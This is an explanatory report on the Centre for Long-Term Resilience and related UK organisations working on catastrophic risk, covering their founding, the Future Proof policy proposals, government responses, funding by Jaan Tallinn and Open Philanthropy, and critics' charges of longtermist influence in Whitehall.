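# The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and other UK organisations working on catastrophic risk

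## What the five organisations are and how the Centre for Long-Term Resilience began

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a London think tank that advises the UK government on threats that could do enormous damage worldwide, chiefly from artificial intelligence (AI) and biology. Two former civil servants founded it as Alpenglow. This report also covers four of the other British organisations in its field. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge did much of the academic work that CLTR draws on. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside FHI and later left the university. The Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada) has different origins and concerns, but it addresses the same officials about AI. Critics have said that some of these organisations, and the philosophy behind them, have too much influence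 in Whitehall, the UK's central government departments and civil service.

### The risks and the ideas behind them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The latter includes futures in which people survive but can never recover, for instance under a tyranny that nobody can overthrow. Avin, Sundaram and colleagues take their wording from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, CSER's submission to a parliamentary committee. Bostrom wrote of the destruction of humanity's "potential for desirable future development", which depends on a judgement about what is desirable that people dispute. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the field's dominant approach defines existential risk by the loss of vast quantities of value, on ethical assumptions that most people do not share.

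A global catastrophic risk is less final than an existential one. Avin and colleagues describe it as a risk of significant loss of life or value across the globe, and note that key works set the threshold at a tenth of the human population or, lower, at ten million deaths. By that measure the Black Death was a global catastrophe. An existential catastrophe has by definition never happened, so nobody can estimate its likelihood by counting past cases, as an official might with floods. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance of one in the next hundred years at one in six, based on his considered judgement. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), an early CLTR report, repeats this figure.

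CLTR's term is "extreme risk", meaning a high-impact threat with global reach. It covers both of the other classes. The examples in CLTR's *About* include an AI-engineered pandemic, but also AI-driven threats to democracies and major accidents from the use of AI in critical national infrastructure, both of which humanity could presumably survive. The broad term suits a body that talks to ministers, because an official can plan for an extreme risk without holding any view about human extinction.

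Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. If the future could hold far more people than are alive now, a longtermist will think extinction much worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone but leaves survivors to rebuild. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and it has helped fund this field. Many effective altruists are longtermists, but neither view requires the other, and a person who rejects both can still want the government to prepare for a pandemic worse than Covid-19.

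### Four neighbours

FHI was the oldest of the five. Bostrom founded it at the University of Oxford in 2005, and it closed in 2024. It was mainly a research institute, and it studied very large questions about humanity's future. In 2021 Ord was a senior research fellow there, and Cassidy Nelson and Gregory Lewis led its biosecurity research group. Its people also advised governments. By 2021 Ord had advised the Prime Minister's Office, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science.

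CSER followed in 2012. According to CSER's *About us*, its founders were the Astronomer Royal Martin Rees, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price. Its first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015. CSER is a University of Cambridge research centre within the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which opened in 2023. It studies biological risks, environmental risks, AI and the management of extreme technological risk in general.

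CSER's approach differs from FHI's. Avin and colleagues warn against listing hazards one by one. They want the government to ask which critical system a threat could break, how the damage could spread across the world, and why people might fail to stop it. A disease becomes a global catastrophe when it kills a large share of those it infects, spreads through transport networks and human contact, and efforts to contain it fail. Each stage offers a chance to intervene. Avin and colleagues also argue that global injustice drives extreme risk, because it leaves societies more vulnerable and hampers efforts to respond. CSER is an academic body, but it wants officials to use its work. In April 2026 the University of Cambridge advertised a post at CSER, *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)*, on a publicly funded project to give civil servants and the public new ways to access research.

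GovAI works only on AI. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded it in 2018 as part of FHI. It succeeded two smaller groups, one started at Yale in 2016 and the other at Oxford in 2017. GovAI says it focuses mainly on the threats that general-purpose AI systems may pose to security. Its researchers study how developers should decide what to release, how governments can regulate developers, what international coordination could achieve, and what effect control over computing power has. Research is its main work, followed by training through fellowships and visitor programmes, and its staff also advise decision-makers. Its alumni have gone on to government, think tanks and AI companies including DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

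GovAI left Oxford because Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The university would not let him hold both appointments, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his Oxford post. The group chose to become an independent non-profit, in June 2021 according to *Centre for the Governance of AI*, an entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. GovAI's leaders had already been considering a non-profit, which promised less administration and more freedom to expand, and most of the group's members by then worked outside Oxford. The public explanation gives no indication of a quarrel with FHI, and several FHI researchers, including Ord, expected to stay involved.

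The move created a possible conflict of interest, because Dafoe was to remain co-leader while working for a company whose regulation GovAI studied. GovAI responded that anyone with a clear conflict would withdraw from the relevant decision, and that no single sector would hold a majority on its board. It was not accepting money from private companies at the time. Ben Garfinkel, who came from FHI, now leads GovAI.

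The Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, established the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 as an independent research institute. Ada is not an existential-risk organisation. Its *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) gives its mission as making data and AI work for people and society, which means ensuring that the benefits are "justly and equitably distributed". Ada does research and advises government as an advocate of the public interest. In 2023 it proposed, among other things, an AI ombudsman to take people's complaints about harm from AI systems, and formal channels for civil society groups to contribute to regulation.

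Ada is included in the comparison because it shows how capable people who did not start from a concern with catastrophic risk see UK AI policy. FHI, CSER, GovAI and CLTR have had staff, authors or board members in common, so agreement among them is weak evidence that a view is right or widely held. Ada's agreement with them, where it occurs, is stronger evidence. Ada also differs from the other four less sharply than the labels suggest. In the same briefing, it wrote of "putative 'existential' risks", using the inner quotation marks to signal doubt, but argued that remedies for those risks and for well-documented harms would probably need the same institutional capabilities.

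### From Alpenglow to CLTR

Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, who founded CLTR, came to the subject from government, and they knew best how departments make decisions and who has to be persuaded. Mercer trained as a lawyer and helped to run a London public affairs consultancy, where his clients included the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. He then joined the Department for International Development, the ministry that ran British overseas aid. According to CSER's profile of him, he was head of external affairs there and served as a policy adviser and speechwriter in the Secretary of State's office. Dannreuther worked in seven government departments, the last being the Cabinet Office, where she was a strategy consultant. CSER also credits her with co-founding HIPE, a grassroots group inside government that helps civil servants have the most impact in their careers.

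The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) was founded in 2019, though some accounts say 2020. Its legal name is still Alpenglow Group Limited, and Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, a reprint of the official filings, gives its date of incorporation as 11 November 2019. The *ALPENGLOW GROUP LIMITED* entry at Companies House, the UK's register of companies, shows that Mercer became a director the same day. The later date probably comes from CLTR itself. In *Appointment of Director of Operations* (2025), a CLTR recruitment brief from May of that year, Mercer put its "inception" five years earlier. Perhaps the company was registered some months before its work began, or perhaps he was rounding.

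The difference of a few months matters because hardly anyone had heard of a new coronavirus in November 2019. CLTR therefore did not begin as a response to Covid-19, although it later used the pandemic as an example in its arguments.

Dannreuther joined the board on 18 December 2020, after three other people had become directors. Niel Bowerman, an AI policy specialist, joined in February 2020, and Nelson and Jade Leung, both researchers, joined on 6 March. Both CSER and CLTR describe Dannreuther as a co-founder, which is consistent with her later appointment because the register lists directors rather than founders. By 2021 Nelson was also leading biosecurity research at FHI. CLTR had close ties to the Oxford researchers almost from the start, although sharing a director does not mean that one organisation controlled the other.

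Alpenglow had changed its name to CLTR by 3 June 2021, when an editor of the EA Forum's entry on CLTR added Alpenglow as its former name. CLTR described itself as a "two-person founding team" when it announced its first two hires, and it planned to reach six people by the summer of 2022. According to Endole, it had 15 employees in the year to November 2024, nearly double the year before. By May 2025 it had a team of 17 and an annual budget of £3.5 million from philanthropic grants. Dannreuther left the board at the end of 2024, while Mercer stayed on as chief executive.

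### The gap it meant to fill

CLTR's founders thought that Britain had the knowledge it needed but was failing to use it. Ord and colleagues called the UK an academic leader on extreme risks, naming FHI, CSER and research groups at Oxford, Cambridge and Warwick, and urged the government to lead in policy too. CLTR thought policymakers paid too little attention to long-term problems because immediate political business kept distracting them. It regarded this as a permanent feature of modern government, whoever was in office.

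This is a new organisation's account of why it was needed, so it may be one-sided. Academics were already talking to Whitehall before CLTR began. Avin and colleagues mention an earlier CSER-sponsored publication on foresight that drew on detailed discussions with UK departments. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed civil servants and others about such risks, and observed that academic discussion was increasingly turning to how to govern them.

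Still, the founders had a point about the form of the advice. CSER's evidence to Parliament contains a way of classifying risks, dozens of academic references and recommendations such as taking "a more systemic approach". A sympathetic official would have to do a lot of work to turn that into a submission to a minister. Future Proof set out actions for the next twelve months, many of them costed, in time for a government spending review. Preparing proposals like these takes a different skill from research, and Mercer and Dannreuther offered that skill.

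CLTR says that it gives government the "extra hands" it needs. It does this by explaining extreme risks to decision-makers, running workshops and "red-teaming" policy decisions, which means deliberately attacking a plan to find its weak points. It also helps to place outside experts in government. CLTR calls itself independent and non-partisan and promises officials impartial thinking, but it also advocates policies of its own. Many think tanks combine these roles, but an adviser who gives a busy department extra capacity also brings a view about what the department should work on.

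CLTR's choice of subjects reflects such a view. It works on AI, biosecurity and how governments manage extreme risks in general. It also counts nuclear weapons and extreme climate impacts as extreme risks, but does not currently focus on them. An earlier version of the EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* listed climate change as a third area of work. In 2021, Ord and colleagues justified concentrating on AI and biosecurity by saying that these received much less attention in policy circles.

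That is recognisably the reasoning of effective altruism, and CLTR lists "some of the ideas of effective altruism" among its inspirations, primarily the focus on problems that are important, neglected and tractable. It also lists academic work on catastrophic risk, private-sector risk management, civil service reform and social justice, the last out of concern for the victims of events like Covid-19. It does not mention longtermism by name in the list.

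### The founders' tie to CSER

By June 2021 both Mercer and Dannreuther were research affiliates of CSER. An affiliate is an outsider whom the centre recognises for contributing to its research. The candidate draws up a proposal with a staff sponsor, and a departmental committee approves it. CSER's *Visitors & Research Affiliates* sets the term at up to one year, renewable if the collaboration continues, with a budget of £250 for trips to Cambridge and related events.

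So the founders were affiliates of CSER, not its employees or its representatives in London. The arrangement suited both sides, because CSER looks to its affiliates for "a link to key stakeholders" as well as help with research, and CLTR proposed to link academics with policymakers. Dannreuther led CLTR's dealings with academics. A later CSER staff list still includes her among the affiliates, along with James Ginns of CLTR and Dafoe, GovAI's founder, but no longer includes Mercer. It also lists Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist formerly at FHI, as a member of CSER's advisory board. Millett became a director of CLTR in November 2024.

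## Joint reports, shared authors and staff moves, 2021 to 2022

The founders' affiliation with CSER soon led to joint work. On 2 June 2021 CLTR published *Future Proof*, a plan for preparing Britain for extreme risks. Mercer and Dannreuther wrote it with Ord and eight other contributors, most of whom worked at FHI or CSER. *Future Proof* contained much of what CLTR would ask of the government over the next two years.

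### The argument and the proposals

Ord and colleagues argued that Covid-19 had created a temporary opportunity. The pandemic had cost Britain over £300 billion in 2020 alone, and the public would support spending to prevent another disaster. They compared this support to an immune response, which fades. They also warned ministers against preparing only for another natural pandemic, because Britain had made a similar mistake before, when its planners prepared for influenza and had no plan for a lockdown. The latest National Risk Register, the government's public list of dangers to the country, had put the possible toll of a new infectious disease other than flu at up to 100 deaths.

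Biosecurity got their worst rating for current government attention, between "amber" and "red". Nelson, Lewis and Piers Millett, who contributed that part, thought laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks were a greater worry this century than natural outbreaks. They wanted one body to be responsible for all biological threats, ideally a new National Centre for Biosecurity, at a cost of £1 million a year. They also wanted companies that make DNA to order to be required to screen for dangerous pathogens, and proposed a £3 million prize for the first group to make metagenomic sequencing useful to doctors. This technique reads all the DNA in a patient's sample and looks for the closest match among known pathogens. With Covid-19, it would have shown a new virus close to the SARS virus.

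Jess Whittlestone, Leung and Markus Anderljung wrote about AI misuse, AI accidents and slower "structural" harms, such as power concentrating in a few companies and states. They also described a human-level AI that did not share human values as an extreme risk. Their five proposals were modest by comparison, and none was a rule for AI companies. They asked for £600,000 a year to track AI progress, £1.5 million a year to bring technical experts into Parliament and the civil service, and a commitment to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The other two concerned the Ministry of Defence's definition of autonomous weapons and security testing of AI systems.

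Haydn Belfield of CSER contributed the part on research funding. Its largest item was £35 million a year for a pool of computing power, free to researchers working on AI safety and socially beneficial uses of AI, who could not match companies' budgets. Belfield and Tildy Stokes repeated Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million a year on reducing existential risk, less than it spent on ice cream, in an accompanying comment, *Boosting R&D spending on extreme risks will make Britain safer*. Stokes was a consultant to CLTR and had co-founded a parliamentary group for future generations.

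Sam Hilton, a CSER affiliate, contributed the section on how the government manages risk. It proposes a dedicated team to attack government plans in exercises, a new safety authority for military software, and the "three lines of defence" scheme described below. It also proposes changing how the Treasury discounts future costs and benefits, which probably owes more to longtermism than any other proposal in Future Proof. The Treasury uses a rate of 3.5 per cent a year, so a loss of £1 million thirty years from now counts as about £356,000 today. Part of that rate reflects "pure time preference", which means giving a benefit less weight merely because it comes later. Ord and colleagues wanted to set that part at zero.

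The priced proposals add up to about £53 million a year, plus the prize, if none of the figures overlap. The computing pool makes up two-thirds of that. These are small sums for a government, and part of the argument was that officials could adopt most of the list without a dispute over funding.

### Who the authors were and where they went

CSER presented Future Proof as the work of its own staff, its affiliates at CLTR and colleagues at FHI. It did not mention OpenAI, where Leung was a policy adviser while she sat on CLTR's board, though Future Proof lists both roles. The information below on later jobs comes mainly from two staff lists, CLTR's *Our Team* from about 2024 and GovAI's *Team* from late 2026.

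| Author | Post in June 2021 | Later posts |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | Senior research fellow, FHI | Still at FHI in February 2022 |
| Angus Mercer | Chief executive, CLTR | Same post |
| Sophie Dannreuther | Director, CLTR | Also head of external affairs, CLTR; left the board at the end of 2024 |
| Haydn Belfield | Research associate and academic project manager, CSER | None traced |
| Jess Whittlestone | Senior research fellow, CSER | Head of AI policy, CLTR, from March 2022; senior adviser there by late 2026 |
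| Jade Leung | Governance and policy adviser, OpenAI; CLTR board member | Chief technology officer, AI Security Institute; AI adviser to the Prime Minister |
| Markus Anderljung | Project manager, GovAI, then part of FHI | Principal researcher, GovAI |
| Cassidy Nelson | Acting co-lead of biosecurity research, FHI; CLTR board member | Head of biosecurity policy, CLTR, by mid-2023 |
| Gregory Lewis | Acting co-lead of biosecurity research, FHI | None traced |
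| Piers Millett | Senior research fellow, FHI; consultant to the World Health Organization | Director of CLTR from November 2024 |
| Sam Hilton | Research affiliate, CSER (an affiliation, not a job) | None traced |

The clearest staff moves were from the universities to CLTR. Whittlestone had been deputy director of a Cambridge programme on the future of AI, and had advised two of the government's AI bodies, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the Office for AI. In 2021, while still outside CLTR, she helped write its AI proposals. From March 2022 her job at CLTR was to develop such proposals and argue for them in Whitehall. CLTR announced her appointment alongside that of its new operations manager, Gabriella Overödder, who had run Effective Altruism Sweden.

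Nelson made a similar move. She was a doctor who had worked on communicable disease in Australia before joining FHI, and CLTR hired her to bring biological threats to the forefront of UK policy (*CLTR appoints Dr Cassidy Nelson as Head of Biosecurity Policy*). By mid-2023, CLTR employed one contributor to the biosecurity part of Future Proof and another to the AI part. Hiring the academics was an obvious step for a think tank that wanted to turn their work into policy. It also means that the same few people sometimes wrote for CLTR, FHI and CSER.

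Leung is the only one of the eleven with a documented later post in government. She became chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced AI. She had earlier helped to found GovAI and then worked at OpenAI, so critics who speak of a "revolving door" mean her career as well as CLTR's placements. The organisations still had ties in late 2026, when GovAI listed Leung, Whittlestone and CLTR's director of AI policy, Hamish Hobbs, as affiliates, and CSER's former executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, sat on GovAI's board.

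Future Proof opens with endorsements from several people, including two with ties to CSER: Martin Rees, who had co-founded it, and Des Browne, a former defence secretary who was a visiting researcher there. Endorsers from outside the centre included Pauline Neville-Jones, who sat on Parliament's joint committee on national security, and Toby Harris, chair of the National Preparedness Commission.

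### Three lines of defence

Ord (2021) proposed the scheme at the centre of the risk-management proposals in *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach to UK Risk Management*. He took it from business, particularly banks, where one group manages a risk, another oversees them and a third audits both. He thought Whitehall paid too little attention to extreme risks and might be failing to identify some of them. It also had no set process for checking whether departments' plans were adequate.

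Ord proposed eight small units across government, each with two to six civil servants. Five would deal with particular dangers (AI, biology, extreme climate change, defence and cyber security, and the electricity grid), and the other three with research, risk management and international work. For example, the business department would be responsible for the risk of a solar storm bringing down the grid. A unit there would handle the day-to-day planning, and the minister would be accountable for the result.

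A Chief Risk Officer at the centre of government would oversee the risk owners. The officer could assign a risk to a minister, judge whether the department's plan was good enough and hold the minister to account if it was not. The role would need seniority and some independence from politics, because the scheme would fail if a department could ignore the officer.

A National Extreme Risks Institute, outside government and with a staff of 13, would independently audit the government's preparations and look for dangers that no department was responsible for. It would send its recommendations to the Chief Risk Officer, who would have to make sure departments carried them out.

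Ord put the cost at £8.26 million a year. About half would pay for the staff, and the rest would fund the Chief Risk Officer's first reforms. He based the second figure on reforms that experts at FHI and CSER had drawn up and priced.

Ord, Mercer and their co-authors acknowledged in Future Proof that the structure might become cut off from ordinary government, but argued that the main problem was a lack of clear accountability and that an oversight committee could handle coordination. They also mentioned the cheaper option of letting the National Audit Office do the auditing, though it would lack specialist knowledge. Ord's own version has another difficulty, because the head of the institute would chair the committee to which the Chief Risk Officer reported, so the auditor would also be one of the officer's supervisors. Future Proof allowed for a parliamentarian to chair the committee instead,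 which would largely solve this.

### Two submissions to the House of Lords

A House of Lords committee was then holding an inquiry into how the government assesses and plans for risk. Ord's submission, *Three lines of defence*, described what appears to be an earlier version of the scheme, with the same structure and price but with a Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks in the overseeing post. Ord added that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million and that about 20 people had expressed interest in leading or working in the new bodies. A government short of money and expertise could find this offer useful, but it could equally worry about a community that designs a public institution and then proposes to help fund and staff it.

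CSER submitted its own evidence, in which Avin and colleagues, including Whittlestone, used "extreme risks" to mean global catastrophic and existential risks together. Future Proof, published a few months later, defines the term in nearly the same words and cites the CSER submission. Avin also helped with parts of Future Proof. The groups therefore did not arrive at the definition independently.

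They differed more in what they wanted officials to do. Ord gave the committee a list of hazards and the probability that each would cause an existential catastrophe in the next century: one in ten for AI that does not share human aims, one in thirty for an engineered pandemic, and one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change. He called these rough personal estimates and said other experts would disagree with them. If they are roughly right, AI and engineered pandemics make up about four-fifths of the total risk, and a government should start with those two.

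Avin and colleagues, who distrusted lists of separate hazards, gave no such figures. They thought how climate change might combine with food shortages, wars and new technologies mattered more than whether it was extreme by itself. An official who accepted this would put more effort into the food and power systems and how a society makes decisions in a crisis, since these are exposed to many threats at once. CSER also asked whether people would regard policies on extreme risk as legitimate, and who should bear the cost. Ord's submission is about the machinery of government and hardly discusses those questions.

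The submissions agreed on more practical matters, including better foresight, a stronger power system and international agreements. But CSER did not propose three lines of defence or a Chief Risk Officer, even though Ord had used work by two of its affiliates, Hilton and Caroline Baylon, to explain what was wrong with the current system.

### The joint paper of February 2022

A year later, the heads of CSER and CLTR backed Ord's scheme in a paper they wrote with him, *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy* (Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer, 2022), which addressed a strategy that the Cabinet Office was preparing. They asked the government to look further ahead in its National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which compares and ranks the dangers facing the country. They also repeated the calls for three lines of defence, a biosecurity centre and more AI expertise.

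The later paper was more accommodating in tone than Future Proof. It dropped the eight units and proposed extra support for departments "in some cases". The Chief Risk Officer became a "Chief Risk Officer-type role", which would not require expertise in particular risks. The paper also suggested "light structures" that might lead to a treaty on risks to the future of humanity, where Future Proof had called for the treaty itself.

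By then they could quote some official statements. The Lords committee had called for a Government Chief Risk Officer and complained that the NSRA neglected risks unlikely to occur within two years. Penny Mordaunt, as Paymaster General, had said in July 2021 that the government needed to follow the work of organisations like the "Oxford Institute on the Future of Humanity", evidently meaning FHI. Her remark is good evidence that FHI had a minister's attention, but it doesn't show whether anyone acted on the advice.

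### What the government did with the proposals

The government published its Resilience Framework in December 2022. CLTR's *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework* welcomed the extension of the NSRA's horizon from two years to five for some risks, but called for 15 to 25 years for slow-building catastrophic and existential risks, and perhaps a separate register for them. In a copy of the framework held by the Covid-19 inquiry, the UK Government (2023) promised a "longer timescale", attention to chronic risks and "external challenge", but did not say who would provide that challenge. The UK Government's later *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 medium- to long-term risks and is close to the separate register CLTR had suggested.

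The Lords committee had made the same complaint as CLTR, and the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* proposed its own improvements to the NSRA's method. The government had begun an external review of that method before *Future Proof* appeared, as Ord and his co-authors acknowledged. According to the UK Government's *Fact Sheet 2*, the original NSRA looked 20 years ahead, so CLTR was partly asking officials to return to an earlier practice. No known official document credits CLTR with the change, and CLTR most likely added pressure to a reform already under way.

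The proposal in Future Proof that attracted the press was for a Chief Risk Officer. Axios, in *The world needs a chief risk officer*, called it the report's most important. Ord's submission to the Lords committee had proposed a Deputy National Security Adviser, so the committee's support for a Chief Risk Officer was not clearly a success for him. Its members could have taken the title from Future Proof, another witness or ordinary business practice.

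The government did not create the post of Chief Risk Officer or adopt the three lines of defence. It created a Head of Resilience, a Resilience Directorate and a new ministerial subcommittee, and promised Parliament an annual statement. CLTR thought the Head of Resilience could grow into something like a Chief Risk Officer, but only if the role had clear oversight powers and also reported to an independent institute. James Ginns, CLTR's head of risk management policy, gave evidence to Parliament on the framework alongside Lord Harris, according to the UK Parliament transcript. In December 2023 CLTR was still calling for a Chief Risk Officer and an institute set up by law.

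Part of Ord's proposal resembles current practice. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 inquiry, the UK Government (2025) described plans that divide the work on each catastrophic risk between the Cabinet Office and a lead department. But governments had long assigned risks to lead departments, and the distinctive part of the proposal was the independent check on those departments.

In 2023 the government published a new Biological Security Strategy against natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. CLTR's *Publication of the refreshed Biological Security Strategy* listed 15 outcomes to reach by 2030, with £1.5 billion a year to support them. In it, Nelson welcomed the aim of covering "the full spectrum of biological threats". She, Lewis and Millett had called for something very similar two years earlier.

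Parliament's joint committee on national security had also recommended a dedicated biosecurity centre in December 2020, six months before Future Proof. The government did not accept this, but it had already announced a review of its 2018 biosecurity strategy, which covered accidental and deliberate threats as well as natural ones. CSER had run a separate exercise in the summer of 2019. According to *Experts 'scan horizon' to help prepare governments for next major biosecurity threat* (2021), 41 people from universities, industry and government submitted 450 questions about the UK's biological security and debated which mattered most.

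Founders Pledge, which advises donors, made the strongest claim for CLTR's influence. It reported in *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* that CLTR had helped the Cabinet Office with the new strategy and that the final text included CLTR's recommendations. Founders Pledge was recommending CLTR to donors at the time, and as evidence that the recommendations were included it linked to CLTR's own response to the strategy. CLTR may well have helped, since it had the specialists and the contacts. But the statement that CLTR reproduced from Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, does not mention CLTR, and the government had also issued a call for evidence to which others could respond.

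## Criticism of longtermist influence in Whitehall, and the replies

Founders Pledge praised CLTR to donors for shaping government policy, but writers on the British left saw the same kind of influence as a danger. Their articles began to appear in November 2022, the month the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors, and the scandal made questions about the movement's money more urgent.

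Critics say that a few wealthy donors fund the whole longtermist network, that its people move back and forth between it and the civil service, that its priorities crowd out attention to the harms AI already causes, and that voters have never had a say on its values.

Most of this criticism is about organisations other than CLTR. The article that names CLTR, along with CSER and FHI, is *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It’s Time We Woke Up* (2023), which the sociologist Matteo Tiratelli wrote for the left-wing site Novara Media. Tiratelli had given away a tenth of their income since 2014, as the effective altruism movement recommends. *Does ‘Longtermism’ belong in Labour?* (Jones and Klemperer, 2022) is about Labour for the Long Term, a pressure group inside the Labour Party. The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, investigated the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government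 body that grew into the AI Security Institute. Findings against the pressure group or the taskforce count against CLTR only if something connects them to it.

### Who pays

A donor can shape a debate without giving orders, by funding applicants who already share its priorities while groups with other priorities stay small. If the same donor also funds the academics whom a think tank cites, an official may hear several people agree without realising that they share a funder, even if everyone involved is sincere.

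The grant records support much of this charge. Most of CLTR's known funding comes from Jaan Tallinn, the co-founder of Skype and CSER, and from Open Philanthropy, whose main backer is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where changing groups of assessors recommend grants, guided by the donors' priorities. The EA Forum entry on CLTR lists three other early donors, citing CLTR's annual report for 2022 for two of them.

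| Year | Donor | Grant to CLTR |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | $1,013,000 and $885,000 |
| 2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund | $100,000 |
| 2022 | Jaan Tallinn | $908,000 |
| In the 2022 annual report | A private foundation, not named | Over £1 million |
| In the 2022 annual report | Powoki Foundation | $100,000 |
| 2023 | Future of Life Institute | $769,000 |
| 2023 | Jaan Tallinn | $60,000 |
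| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn | $1,083,000 |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | £4 million over three years, plus up to £3 million in matching funds |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | $527,000, plus up to $38,000 in matching funds |
| 2026 | Jaan Tallinn | $429,000, plus up to $650,000 in matching funds |
| 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $3,000 |

The donors pay the matching sums only if CLTR raises money elsewhere. Excluding these sums, Tallinn's grants come to about $4.9 million. Open Philanthropy gave its £4 million for general support, and Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, lists the same grant on its page *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. The Open Philanthropy grant covers about 38 per cent of CLTR's £3.5 million annual budget if spent evenly, and Tallinn's 2025 grant covers about another 12 per cent. The two donors were therefore paying for about half of CLTR's work, before any matching money.

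Tallinn's grants also passed through the movement's own institutions. The Centre for Effective Altruism received the 2021 and 2022 grants on CLTR's behalf, and Founders Pledge has received the later ones. Founders Pledge, the charity adviser that made the strongest claim for CLTR's influence, therefore also handles some of CLTR's income.

Tiratelli wrote that CLTR had received over £2 million a year, a substantial part of it from Tallinn and the American writer Sam Harris. The annual figure is probably too high. Tallinn's three grants in 2021 and 2022 were worth roughly £2.1 million in total at the exchange rates of the time, and with the other early donors the known total for the two years is a little over £3 million. CLTR may have had unlisted donors, or Tiratelli may have mistaken a total for a yearly rate. Tallinn was certainly a major donor, but Harris appears in neither the Fund's table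 nor the EA Forum entry. Tiratelli also compared CLTR with the Institute for Public Policy Research, a much better-known left-wing think tank that raised £2.7 million in 2021, which is less than CLTR's 2025 budget.

The other organisations share some of these donors. Tallinn has given GovAI about $1.6 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2021, with up to $970,000 more in matching pledges. FHI received about $740,000 through the Fund in 2020 and 2021, not counting GovAI's share, and CSER received about $290,000 between 2019 and 2021. Both figures include money for joint projects with an American charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Tiratelli reported that Moskovitz gave FHI a further $13 million, and Jones and Klemperer named Elon Musk as another FHI funder. Tallinn also gave $171,000 in 2021 to the parliamentary group for future generations that Tildy Stokes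 had co-founded.

Ada is the exception, because the Nuffield Foundation set it up and the Fund's table lists no grant to it. The charge of common funding therefore applies to the other four, though Tallinn's share of CSER's income may be small, since a university centre can also win public research grants.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) replies that it is independent and non-partisan, and it repeated this in October 2024 in the announcement that thanked Open Philanthropy for its grant. Being non-partisan concerns political parties, whereas the critics were complaining about donors. CLTR has a better case on independence, because general support leaves it free to decide how to spend the money and no known document shows a donor telling it what to recommend.

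Open Philanthropy said the grant fell within its focus areas of AI and biosecurity, which are CLTR's two main subjects. CLTR had once worked on climate change as well, but the grant is unlikely to explain its narrower focus, because the EA Forum entry had stopped listing climate by September 2023, a year before the grant. Still, an organisation that depends on two people for half its budget has a strong reason to stay close to their interests.

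A related question is whether CLTR is independent of the AI industry. TIME wrote in 2023 that Jess Whittlestone, then CLTR's head of AI policy, hoped to take extreme risks seriously without the conflicts of interest of people who work for AI companies. CLTR's donors have closer ties to the industry. Anthropic named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as another participant when it announced its first large funding round in May 2021.

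### Who moves in and out of government

The complaint about a "revolving door" is partly about access. Former officials know whom to call, and serving officials may hope to work for the organisations that advise them. Over time, officials end up judging advice from their former colleagues. An expert on policing algorithms or welfare systems, who has no such contacts, may find it harder to get officials' attention.

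Tiratelli took the phrase from an unnamed source in the Cabinet Office, who applied it to the research centres at Oxford and Cambridge. The article's first example is CLTR, because two former civil servants founded it. The second is Impactful Government Careers, a mentoring service run by a civil servant who had taken time away from government, with money from the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to Tiratelli, the service had helped start informal networks of civil servants interested in longtermism. The article also mentions two details that reveal little about policy. Dominic Cummings, later Boris Johnson's adviser, called himself an "advocate" of effective altruism in 2016, and Johnson was rumoured to have read one of its books.

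A few people have moved between government and these organisations. Among the contributors to *Future Proof*, the only moves were CLTR's founders leaving government and Jade Leung joining it, though the seniority of Leung's post makes the moves matter more than their number suggests. The hiring also has an innocent explanation, since few people outside the companies understood the most advanced AI models in 2023, and a government that wanted to test them would probably have had to recruit from a narrow group. There is still a risk that people from such a group will share the same blind spots.

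The Citizens made a more detailed case about the Taskforce, and Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* presented it to a wider audience in October 2023. Both versions focus on four people, two of whom had close ties to effective altruism, and neither mentions CLTR.

Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021. He was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2017, when it gave OpenAI $30 million, and he shared a home with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky later advised Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, which became one of the Taskforce's partners. The centre did have wealthy backers in the movement. The Fund's records show that Tallinn gave it about $2.2 million in 2022 and $3.2 million for its model-testing team in the first half of 2023.

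Byline Times overstated the case against David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, when it reported that Krueger had "personally received" about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists its part of this as a $1 million grant to a university charity for Krueger's research group at Cambridge. Such a grant ties Krueger to the donor, but it is not personal income.

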